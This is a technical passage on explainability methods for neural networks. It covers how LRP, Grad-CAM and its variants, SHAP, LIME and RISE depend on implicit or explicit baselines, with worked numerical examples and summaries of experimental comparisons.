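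The $z^+$ rule also has a problem that can't be seen from its root points. Sixt et al. (2020) showed that when all layers use rules of this kind, the backward pass multiplies many non-negative matrices, and the result soon has almost the same pattern whatever relevance it starts from. The heatmap therefore barely changes when one explains a different class, or even when one randomises the weights of the last layer.

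Defenders have replied in two ways. Kohlbrenner et al. (2020) combined the $z^+$ rule in the convolutional layers with the basic rule in the fully connected layers above them, and their maps did change with the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this but note that if the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid, the fully connected layers can only brighten or dim each of those cells in an otherwise fixed map. Arras et al. (2022) applied LRP to a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects and claimed that their maps did not have the problem at all. Sixt and Landgraf repeated that work and found that the maps looked the same for the correct answer, an incorrect answer and a different question.

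### Do conspicuous pixels get higher scores?

Multiplying by the input could favour bright pixels regardless of what the model has learned. In LRP's best-known success, Lapuschkin et al. (2019) applied it to a classifier of horses and cars and found that the heatmaps highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) asks whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

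They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using three versions of a dataset with 4,800 photographs of each. In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a pale, translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, and in the third version, no image did. The networks trained on the confounded version clearly learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, was 0.92 on confounded test images and 0.79 on balanced ones.

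Clark and colleagues then explained the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image, so a ratio of 2 means the watermark's pixels were twice as important as average. The table gives the mean ratios for dogs.

| Training images | Epsilon rule, watermark | Epsilon rule, no watermark | Alpha-beta rule, watermark | Alpha-beta rule, no watermark |
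|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.84 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| Balanced | 1.65 | 1.06 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| No watermarks | 2.17 | 1.21 | 2.87 | 1.15 |

LRP gives the watermark high scores even in networks whose training data didn't associate it with dogs. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 67% of the variation in its relative importance for the epsilon rule and 54% for the alpha-beta rule. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 3% for either rule. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, gave the watermark a relative importance of 1.58. A bright watermark in an LRP map therefore doesn't show that the model has learned a shortcut.

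The scores may still be correct as attributions, because a watermark can affect a network's output without carrying information about the class, especially if the network has never seen one. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test images had them, with an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90. A high score might reflect this effect on the output. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, so a pixel that counted against the class added to the watermark's importance.

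In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues tested the role of the pixel values by inverting the encoding, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. They trained new networks, which were about as accurate as the old ones. The pictures were the same, but the pale watermark now consisted of small numbers. Under the epsilon rule, the watermark's relative importance was lower with the watermark present than without it. Kindermans and colleagues had demonstrated the dependence on zero by adjusting biases, and this result shows that it also appears in networks trained from scratch on photographs.

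With the alpha-beta rule, however, the watermark still raised the importance of its area. That rule also multiplies by the input, so the multiplication can't be the whole explanation. Clark and colleagues suggest that the alpha-beta rule responds more to sharp edges. They used $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, as Lapuschkin et al. had.

Clark and colleagues found a similar dependence on feature values with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, encoded as hue, lightness and saturation. Both LRP rules gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whether or not brightness had been a clue to the class during training. All these results come from one type of convolutional network with default settings, and they did not test $z^B$ or $w^2$, the rules designed to avoid a reference of zero in the pixels.

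## How Grad-CAM compares a hidden layer with zero activation

Grad-CAM also works backwards from the class score, but it stops at a hidden layer before the pixels, so the encoding of colours affects it less than it affects LRP. The two digit networks that Kindermans and colleagues built have the same hidden activations, so Grad-CAM gives them the same heatmaps. Grad-CAM still compares the input with a zero, but that zero is inside the network and can't be viewed as an image.

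### From gradients to a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually apply the method to the last convolutional layer. Its channels respond to meaningful patterns such as parts of objects, and it still records where in the image they occur. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on the image and record the activation $A^k_{ij}$ of each channel $k$ at each position $(i,j)$.
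2. Compute the gradient of the class score $y$ with respect to each of these activations. The score is the one before softmax, the final step that turns the scores of all classes into probabilities.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ positions of each activation map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Use these averages to weight the maps, add the maps up, and set negative totals to zero:

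$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and scale it for display.

In VGG16, $L$ has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a standard image.

The method generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou et al. proposed for networks with a particular ending. In these networks, global average pooling reduces each activation map to its mean, and a single linear layer computes the class score from the means:

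$$y = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The second expression swaps the order of the sums, which divides the score among positions. The part in brackets is CAM's heatmap. Here the gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every position, so Grad-CAM produces the same map up to a constant factor. Using CAM on a network with different final layers requires rebuilding and retraining the network. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this raised VGG16's classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%.

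### The baseline behind the weights

These formulas mention no baseline, but they imply one. Multiplying a gradient by an activation is gradient times input applied to a hidden layer, so it estimates what the score would lose if the activations dropped to zero:

$$y(A) - y(0) \approx \sum_k \sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

Here $y(0)$ is the score that the rest of the network would return if every activation in the layer were zero.

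When only global average pooling and a linear layer follow the hidden layer, the estimate is exact. Setting the hidden layer to zero lowers the score from $y$ to the bias $b$, and Grad-CAM's map sums to $y - b$ before its negative values are dropped. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) notes that ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end with these two layers.

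VGG16 has several fully connected layers after its convolutions, so its gradients can change as the activations are reduced to zero. Suppose two maps each contain a single activation of 2, and the later layers return the score $1 - \max(0, 1 - A^1 - A^2)$. The score is 1 whenever the activations sum to at least 1, so both gradients are zero and Grad-CAM's heatmap is blank, even though setting both activations to zero would lower the score to 0. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) addresses this by replacing the gradients with terms from integrated gradients.

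### What averaging the gradients does

Averaging the weights causes a separate error. Suppose a map has two positions with activations of 3 on the left and 1 on the right, and the final layer gives them weights of 0 and 4. The score is 4, all of it from the right. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by the average weight of 2, which gives 6 on the left and 2 on the right. The left position gets the higher value even though it contributes nothing to the score, and the two values sum to 8 instead of 4.

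Draelos and Carin identified this problem and proposed HiResCAM, which skips the averaging:

$$L = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

In the example, it gives 0 and 4. When a network's last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, the products in this formula are the terms that the final layer adds up, so the map is exact. Draelos and Carin do not guarantee this for either method when several fully connected layers follow.

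The HiResCAM paper measured Grad-CAM's error on two networks, each with a single fully connected layer and no average pooling, trained on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. The mean distance between Grad-CAM's maps and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always zero because its formula also defines the true contributions for these networks.

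Grad-CAM's maps looked better to people than HiResCAM's, although they were less accurate. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, and for most classes the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For one of the networks, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1%). But on chest scans with lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall in examples where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

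In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image. Most CAM-based methods still gave positive scores to that part. Grad-CAM can do this because, if the part the network uses gives a channel a positive weight, that weight applies to the channel's whole map, including positions that have no connection to the output.

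### What zero activation stands for

After a ReLU, a zero means that a filter's total input was zero or negative. Loosely speaking, the filter has not detected its pattern, and in an all-zero layer none of the filters has.

As with LRP's zero signal, a blank image may not produce zero activation in the hidden layer. Suppose a hidden unit outputs $\max(0, x+1)$ for a pixel of brightness $x$, and the score is five times this output. For $x = 3$ the score is 20, and Grad-CAM attributes all 20 to the unit's position. If the pixel were black, the unit would still output 1 and the score would be 5, so blacking out the pixel removes only 15. A channel that responds to smooth areas such as clear sky might be more active for a blank image than for the photograph.

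Zero activation is less meaningful in a layer without a ReLU. In vision transformers, people usually apply Grad-CAM to the output of a layer normalisation, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) does. Layer normalisation centres the values at each position and rescales them to a standard spread, then applies a learned adjustment. A zero is therefore usually a middling value rather than an absent signal, and the layer practically never outputs zero in all channels at once.

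### A cell of the map is not a patch of pixels

Laying the enlarged heatmap over the photograph suggests that each cell scores the pixels beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust", but adds that convolutional networks preserve rough locations.

A cell's receptive field is the area of the image that can influence it. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, this is a square of 196 × 196 pixels, so a cell near the centre can respond to about three quarters of a standard image. In the enlarged heatmap, the same cell covers only 16 × 16 pixels. Setting the cell to zero is therefore different from blacking out the pixels beneath it. Zeroing the cell removes whatever the layer computed there, including the influence of distant pixels, but the neighbouring cells still carry information about the pixels beneath it. Blacking out those pixels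 can change most of the layer's 196 cells.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with those from occlusion, which does remove pixels, on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a method that follows gradients back to the pixels. They take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model. The correlation is still weak, though the coarse grid may be partly responsible.

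### Variants that state what is missing

Several later methods keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum of activation maps but define the weights by an explicit removal.

Ablation-CAM, by Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, sets one whole map to zero, reruns the rest of the network and uses the relative drop in the score as the weight. If $y_k$ is the score without map $k$,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{y - y_k}{y}$$

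This turns Grad-CAM's implied reference into a state that the network actually processes, at the price of one run per channel.

LIFT-CAM, introduced by Jung and Oh (2021) in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, treats each map as a feature that is either present or all zeros, and uses its Shapley value as the weight. It estimates these values with DeepLIFT in one backward pass, and the weights sum to $y(A) - y(0)$. In the earlier example, where either of two activations is enough, LIFT-CAM gives each map a weight of one half. Ablation-CAM gives both a weight of zero, just as occlusion did with the two tumour patches. Jung and Oh justify the zeros by noting that a map of zeros adds nothing to the heatmap, but this doesn't show that the layer would output zeros for an image without the pattern.

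XGrad-CAM keeps the gradients but averages them with the activations as weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}$$

Multiplying this weight by the map and summing over positions gives the numerator, so the heatmap's total matches the first-order estimate. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) describes the method as an attempt to satisfy axioms of sensitivity and conservation.

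Score-CAM enlarges each activation map, multiplies the input image by it as a soft mask, and runs the network on the result. Each map's weight depends on how far the class score rises above the score for a baseline image. *Score-CAM* (2019) lists this baseline image as an input to the algorithm. The method resembles RISE, but its masks come from the network instead of being random.

The table applies these methods to the example with activations of 3 and 1, where only the right position matters.

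| Method | What it sets to zero | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Nothing (implied: the layer) | 6 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | Nothing (implied: the layer) | 0 | 4 |
| XGrad-CAM | Nothing (implied: the layer) | 3 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | One map at a time | 3 | 1 |
| LIFT-CAM | Sets of maps, estimated | 12 | 4 |

Every method with a single weight per map scores the left position three times as high as the right, because even a better weight scales every position in the map equally.

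Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM can also distort the explanation of a network for which plain Grad-CAM is exact. Suppose a network with global average pooling has two maps with two positions each. The first map is (10, 0) and has a weight of 1 in the final layer, and the second is (0, 2) and has a weight of 5. Each position contributes 5 to the score of 10, and Grad-CAM gives them equal values. Removing either map lowers the score by 5, so LIFT-CAM weights both maps by 5 and gets 50 at the first position and 10 at the second. The size of the activations counts twice, first in the weight and then in the map itself. LIFT-CAM's completeness applies only to the channel weights, which sum to the score of 10, and not to the values at each position.

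Jung and Oh compared the methods on VGG16 with ImageNet photographs. The first column below shows the cosine similarity between each method's weights and Shapley values estimated from 10,000 orderings of the maps. Average drop is the percentage of confidence the classifier loses when the heatmap dims everything it doesn't highlight, so lower is better. Drop in deletion is the loss when the highlighted part is dimmed instead, so higher is better. The last column shows the share of the heatmap inside a box around the object.

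| Method | Similarity to Shapley values | Average drop | Drop in deletion | Inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 31.89 | 30.60 | 47.76% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 31.36 | 30.48 | 47.91% |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 29.91 | 27.52 | 51.14% |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 29.41 | 32.52 | 51.87% |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 29.15 | 32.95 | 52.43% |

Grad-CAM's weights are far from the Shapley values, but its heatmaps do only slightly worse than LIFT-CAM's on ImageNet. The gap is much wider on PASCAL VOC, where the average drop is 30.73 for Grad-CAM and 17.15 for LIFT-CAM. Score-CAM's low similarity to the Shapley values isn't necessarily a fault, because the Shapley values here are computed relative to zero activation, while Score-CAM uses a baseline image. The two confidence tests also dim pixels, so they introduce their own pixel reference.

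### Removing positions instead of channels

Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM remove a pattern from the whole image. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) instead removes a position by setting all its channels to zero, which is closer to what a heatmap displays. With a first-order approximation of the score around the actual activations, the Shapley value of a position is the sum of gradient times activation over its channels. This sum is HiResCAM's score for the position, and also Grad-CAM's when the gradients are constant across each map.

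Cai then adds the second-order term. With $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, the value of position $j$ becomes

$$\phi_j = \sum_k \Big[\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_j} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A^\top H)^k_j\Big] A^k_j$$

In the product example from the discussion of LRP, where the signals are 2 and 3, the new term subtracts 3 from each signal's score of 6. Each signal is left with 3, its correct Shapley value.

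The resulting method, ShapleyCAM, averages the bracket over positions just as Grad-CAM averages gradients. It took 40 minutes to explain the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM and more than 32 hours for Score-CAM. The results barely changed, with the share of images for which the heatmap raised the classifier's confidence rising from 40.05% to 40.17%. Cai regards such gains as support for the second-order term, but a ResNet's ReLUs make it piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its class score are zero almost everywhere. The correction therefore comes only from the logarithm of the softmax probability, which Cai adds to the class score.

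### Choosing a layer changes the reference

Zero activation is a different state in each layer. In the example with $\max(0, x+1)$, setting the unit to zero removes 20 points, but setting the layer below it to zero removes only 15, because the bias still activates the unit. Draelos and Carin note that HiResCAM applied to the image itself is gradient times input, and the reference is then an all-zero image. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps distinguish between classes less well in shallower layers.

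Even neighbouring layers can give different results. The "last convolutional layer" of a ResNet is not the layer just before pooling. Between them, the network normalises the convolution's output, adds a shortcut from earlier layers and applies a ReLU. Setting the convolution's output to zero therefore leaves the shortcut's signal in place. Cai tested both layers in ResNet-50 and reports these average drops:

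| Method | Layer before pooling | Last convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 13.84 | 16.91 |
| HiResCAM | 13.84 | 18.00 |
| XGrad-CAM | 13.84 | 40.03 |
| ShapleyCAM | 13.85 | 16.98 |
| Random weights | 67.35 | 67.85 |

The first three methods are identical before pooling because the gradients are constant there. XGrad-CAM does far worse one step earlier, before the ReLU, probably because its formula divides by the sum of a map's activations. Those activations can be negative, so their sum can be close to zero, which makes the weight enormous. Jung and Oh point out that XGrad-CAM's derivation covers only ReLU networks.

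The effect was larger in Swin Transformers, a family of image models that also end in average pooling. Grad-CAM clearly outperformed random weights when applied to the normalisation layer just before pooling, but it didn't beat them on any of Cai's three main measures when applied to the first normalisation layer of the last block. Cai suggests that simple polynomial approximations may not capture the attention mechanism between the two layers. Reporting only that Grad-CAM was used on the last block therefore leaves out a choice that can determine whether the heatmap is meaningful.

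### Evidence against the class

Step 4 of Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues do this to show only what supports the class, and because maps without this step sometimes highlighted other objects and located the target less well.

Suppose one image has two positions that contribute 6 and −4 to the score, and another has positions that contribute 2 and 0. Both images score 2. After Grad-CAM drops the negative value and scales each map to a maximum of 1, both heatmaps show 1 and 0. The first image contains strong evidence against the class and the second contains none, but the reader can't see this difference in the heatmaps. Dropping and rescaling values also breaks completeness, even in networks where the signed map had it.

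Negating the gradients recovers the values that the ordinary Grad-CAM map sets to zero, with their signs reversed, before any scaling. Selvaraju and colleagues call the resulting maps counterfactual explanations because they highlight the regions that lower the score. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the counterfactual map for "cat" should highlight the dog. Scaling the two maps separately hides whether the evidence for the class is stronger than the evidence against it.

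Some variants of Grad-CAM drop negative values before adding up the channels. LayerCAM removes negative gradients first, so a position where one channel contributes 5 and another −5 scores 5 instead of 0. Cai argues that the sum should come first, because the Shapley value of a position is its net contribution. In Cai's experiments, methods that drop negative values early tended to highlight the main object whichever class they were explaining. For example, they marked the animals in a photograph even when the class was a yellow orchid, which the network ranked least likely.

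Explaining the probability instead of the raw score brings some of the opposing evidence back. Cai proves that, before negative values are set to zero, Grad-CAM's map for the probability of class $c$ is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $E_k$ is the map for its raw score. Regions that support a rival class now count against $c$. In one photograph, the raw-score map for "tiger cat" also highlighted a boxer dog, and the probability map did not. But when the network is almost certain, the rival probabilities are close to zero and the whole map fades. For an axolotl that the network recognised with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, the probability map failed to highlight the animal at all.

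## One prediction explained by all five methods

Running all five methods on the same prediction makes it easier to tell which disagreements come from the reference and which come from how each method calculates its scores. Two small models are enough. The first is linear, so anyone can check by hand how changing the reference affects the scores. The second responds to either of two patches, and the scores depend on how much a method uses the model's output at the reference.

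### A linear model with two patches

Suppose an image consists of two patches with brightness 4 and 1, and a model computes

$$f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2$$

The output for this image is 9. The five methods score the patches as follows.

| Method | Setting | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Data with a mean of 2 in each patch | 1 × (4 − 2) = 2 | 3 × (1 − 2) = −3 |
| LIME | Grey fill of 3, no penalty on coefficients | 1 × (4 − 3) = 1 | 3 × (1 − 3) = −6 |
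| RISE | Zero fill, each patch kept with probability 0.5 | (9 + 6) / 2 = 7.5 | (9 + 5) / 2 = 7 |
| LRP, basic rule | Zero signal | 1 × 4 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Grad-CAM | Both patches in one activation map | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

RISE has four equally likely masks here. The model returns 9 with both patches visible, 6 with only the first, 5 with only the second and 2 with neither. RISE scores each patch by averaging the two outputs obtained with that patch visible. LRP assigns the remaining 2 points of the output to the bias. If the bias gets no share, all 9 points go to the patches, as 5.14 and 3.86. Grad-CAM averages the gradients 1 and 3, and multiplies both activations by the result.

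SHAP and LIME give the second patch a negative score, while LRP and Grad-CAM give it a positive one. Brightening this patch always raises the output, so the sign depends only on whether the patch is brighter or darker than the reference. Its brightness of 1 is below the data mean of 2 used by SHAP and the grey fill of 3 used by LIME, but above the zero used by LRP and Grad-CAM. RISE's score of 7 is also positive, but the sign alone means little because a patch with no effect would score 5.5, the mean output over all masks.

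The ranking also changes with the method. The second patch has the larger absolute score under SHAP and LIME, and the first has the larger one under LRP, RISE and Grad-CAM.

In a linear model, a patch's score is its weight times the difference between its brightness and the reference brightness. The next table shows these scores for references in which both patches have the same brightness.

| Brightness of the reference | First patch | Second patch | Sum | Output at the reference |
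|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | −6 | −5 | 14 |
| 4 | 0 | −9 | −9 | 18 |

SHAP and LIME return the same row whenever they use the same reference, as does RISE after Hatakeyama and colleagues' correction. LRP can also produce any row if one subtracts the reference from the brightness values and corrects the bias to match. With a reference of 2, for example, the patches receive 2 and −3 and the bias receives 10. Ancona and colleagues similarly prove that, with a baseline of zero, LRP with the epsilon rule, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, gradient times input and occlusion give identical scores on a linear model.

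Grad-CAM is the exception because no choice of reference in the table gives its scores of 8 and 2. These sum to 10, but the output falls by only 7 when both activations drop to zero. The mismatch arises because Grad-CAM averages the gradients. If each patch had its own activation map with a single position, there would be nothing to average and Grad-CAM would return 4 and 3, like LRP.

### A model that needs only one of the patches

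The second model is

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

Both patches have a brightness of 1, and an absent patch has a brightness of 0. The model returns 1 if at least one patch is present and 0 otherwise, like the classifier in the earlier example of a tumour visible in two patches. Every method now uses zero as its reference, but the scores still differ.

- SHAP and LIME with equal weights give each patch 0.5, and RISE gives each patch 1, as in the tumour example. LIME's fitted line has an intercept of 0.25, so it predicts 1.25 for the original image instead of 1.
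- LRP gives both patches 0. The network's one hidden unit computes the maximum in the formula, and it is inactive for this image. The output of 1 therefore comes entirely from the bias of the last layer.
- Grad-CAM gives both patches 0, because both gradients are zero.

SHAP, LIME and RISE run the model on altered inputs, including the one with both patches hidden, where the output drops to 0. LRP and Grad-CAM extrapolate from the gradient at the actual input. Dimming either patch slightly doesn't change the output, so a straight-line extrapolation predicts an output of 1 even with both patches gone.

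Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also use a backward pass, but they avoid this result and give each patch 0.5. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the path from the baseline. Each gradient is 1 between brightness 0 and 0.5, and 0 after that, so each patch gets 0.5. DeepLIFT reaches the same values because it runs the network on the zero input, where the hidden unit is active.

Running the model on altered inputs is not enough to give the patches substantial scores either. Occlusion hides one patch at a time, so it gives both patches 0, as LRP does. LIME with its default kernel width gives them about 0.001 each. It also runs the model with both patches hidden, but that mask has a weight of only 0.0003, so the line is fitted almost entirely to the other three masks, which it matches almost perfectly. The methods differ in how much the output at the reference counts in the final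 score, so the equal weights in the example above matter as much as the decision to alter the input.

Scores of 0 still accurately describe the effect of removing one patch alone. Ancona and colleagues define a property called sensitivity-n, which holds if the scores of any $n$ features sum to the change in output when those features are removed together. For this model, sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0, because removing one patch changes nothing. Sensitivity-2 requires them to sum to 1, as scores of 0.5 and 0.5 do, because removing both patches changes the output by 1. No pair of scores can meet both conditions, and Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study meet all such conditions only when the model behaves linearly.

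Changing the reference can also remove the disagreement. If a missing patch has a brightness of 0.5 instead of 0, the model returns 1 whichever patches are missing. SHAP and LIME then give both patches a score of 0, as LRP and Grad-CAM do.

### Both examples side by side

The table lists the results together. "Completeness" compares the sum of the two patches' scores with the model's output at the input minus its output at the method's reference.

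| Method | Linear example | Either patch is enough | Reference | Does the model run there? | Completeness | Meaning of a zero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2, −3 | 0.5, 0.5 | Data with mean 2; then zero | Yes | Both examples | Adding the patch never changes the output, or the changes cancel on average |
| LIME, equal weights | 1, −6 | 0.5, 0.5 | Grey fill of 3; then zero | Yes | Both examples, but not in general | The mean output is the same with the patch visible or hidden |
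| RISE | 7.5, 7 | 1, 1 | Zero fill | Yes, for one mask in four | Neither | The mean output is zero over the masks that keep the patch |
| LRP, basic rule | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | Zero signal | No | Linear example only | The patch's value or its gradient is zero |
| Grad-CAM | 8, 2 | 0, 0 | Zero activation | No | Neither | The weighted activations at that position sum to zero or less |

The last column is easy to overlook when reading a heatmap. In the linear example, a patch that has no effect on the model would score 0 under SHAP but 5.5 under RISE. A patch that affects the model can also score 0, for instance if its brightness equals the reference or another patch makes it redundant.

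LIME's sums are complete here only because there are two patches. With equal weights, its scores are Banzhaf values, and Covert and colleagues point out that these have the advantage that merging two features doesn't change their total. If there are three patches and any one is enough, LIME gives each patch 0.25 and SHAP gives each one third. When two of the patches are merged, LIME gives the merged patch 0.5, the sum of its parts, but SHAP lowers the pair's share from two thirds to a half. Covert and colleagues don't say which property is preferable, since that may depend on the use. For images, where a segmentation algorithm decides which pixels belong together, a user might reasonably care about either property.

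### How much disagreement comes from the baseline?

Trained networks are nonlinear but can behave almost linearly. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and compared five attribution methods that all used zero as the absent value. For nearly every number of words removed, each method's scores matched the change in output almost perfectly. Each word evidently contributed to the output almost independently of the others, so there was little reason for the methods' scores to differ once they shared a reference.

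Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, go further and conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement between methods. They reach this conclusion by distinguishing two ways to compare explanations. Studies of disagreement usually rank the features within a single prediction. The alternative is to follow one feature across many predictions and check whether two methods' scores for it rise and fall together.

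These comparisons can give opposite answers. In the linear example, LRP's score for the second patch is $3x_2$ and SHAP's is $3x_2 - 6$. Over many images the two scores correlate perfectly, although they often differ in sign and lead to different rankings. Koenen and Wright found the same pattern on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The methods disagreed about which features ranked highest for a given person, but their scores for each feature correlated strongly across people, except for methods that use the plain gradient.

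They then trained networks on simulated tables in which they knew each feature's true effect. In one set of simulations, with 12 features and 200 repetitions, they measured how well each method's scores correlated with the true effects. When they standardised the numerical features, so that zero was also the mean, most methods agreed, except the plain gradient methods and LRP with the alpha-beta rule. Without standardisation, methods with a reference of zero did worse as the effects became less linear. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT could correct for this by using each feature's mean as the baseline, but basic LRP has no such setting.

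The claim that baselines are the main cause fits these results for linear effects, but less well for nonlinear ones. Even with standardised features, where LRP's reference of zero equals the mean, basic LRP correlated only moderately with the true nonlinear effects. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did much better, so some of the disagreement remains even when the references match. Koenen and Wright attribute LRP's weakness to its reliance on a first-order approximation, which is also why it scores both patches at zero in the second example.

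Koenen and Wright ran another simulation with 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether each method ranked those ten highest. Methods that average over many references, such as DeepSHAP, did clearly better than methods that use the mean as a single baseline, although the two groups had matched the true effects almost equally well in the earlier simulations.

Koenen and Wright did not estimate how much of the disagreement the baseline explains. Their simulated features were independent and had separate effects on the outcome, so none of the simulations resembled the second example, in which one patch makes the other redundant. They also did not test LIME, RISE or Grad-CAM.

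### Changing the baseline of a trained network

A more direct test keeps the network and the method fixed and changes only the baseline. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* with a network that forecasts Lorenz-63, a set of three equations from 1963 that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The system's state moves around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings, and near the centre a tiny change can send it to the other lobe. The network receives the three variables and predicts their values a short time later, with almost no error.

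With the mean state as the baseline, integrated gradients assigned importance roughly symmetrically across the two lobes. Higgs and colleagues then changed the baseline to an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe. The importance of all three variables fell to almost zero near that state and grew towards the right lobe, where values were farthest from the baseline. They conclude that an "important" variable may simply be one whose value is far from the chosen baseline, as in the linear example.

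Higgs and colleagues also changed SHAP's background from the mean state to real states close to the one they were explaining. The resulting map resembled one of plain gradients, with high importance near the centre, where small changes matter most. A local background limits SHAP to small changes, so it measures almost the same thing as a gradient. In the example where either patch is enough, a background of slightly dimmer images would likewise give both patches 0. Higgs and colleagues compared the maps visually and presented them as illustrations, without recommending either baseline.

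Higgs and colleagues review a climate study that shows why someone might want several baselines. Mamalakis et al. (2023) trained a network to estimate the global mean temperature from a map of temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the explanation showed why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and it highlighted the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, it showed why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and it highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. According to Higgs and colleagues, the study also found that integrated gradients and SHAP methods gave almost identical results when they shared a baseline.

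Higgs and colleagues also compared seven methods on 500 states of the Lorenz system. The scores fell into three groups:

- plain gradients;
- gradient times input and three versions of LRP;
- integrated gradients and exact Shapley values.

Gradient times input had a correlation of 0.95 with LRP under the epsilon and gamma rules, but only 0.68 under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The choice of propagation rule therefore changed the attributions noticeably, even though the methods in this group nominally share one kind of reference.

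Because the system's equations are known, the researchers could also apply each group's formula to the true dynamics. Scores from LRP (apart from the alpha-beta rule), integrated gradients and Shapley values had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the size of the results from their own group's formula. Correlations with the results from a different group's formula were 0.19 to 0.33.

Higgs and colleagues explain the groups by the type of baseline, which is implicit in the second group and explicit in the third. However, both groups may use the same baseline. The network's inputs are standardised, so an all-zero input is the mean state, which is also the baseline they chose for integrated gradients and SHAP. If gradient times input uses the standardised values, its implicit baseline is the mean state too. The groups would then differ for the same reason as in the second example, because the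 second group extrapolates from the input and the third runs the model on inputs between the original and the baseline.

### Varying removal and summary separately

Covert and colleagues instead varied both the removal rule and the summary. They tested 80 combinations, including the 68 new methods mentioned earlier, across three datasets. Because each combination differs from some others in only one choice, their results can help separate the effects of the reference and the summary.

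The comparison on the census data covered 30 combinations of removal rule and summary for 256 people. RISE's summary, the mean output when a feature is present, produced the most unusual explanations. Shapley and Banzhaf values were relatively close to each other. Among the removal rules, replacing a feature with one typical value and drawing it uniformly from its range produced explanations that stood out from the rest. Rules that drew values from the data produced explanations that were much more alike.

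RISE's offset accounts for part of the large difference for its summary. Covert and colleagues measured the distance between lists of scores, and the offset increases that distance without changing the order of the features. For a user who looks only at the ranking, the choice of removal rule would therefore matter more than this result suggests.

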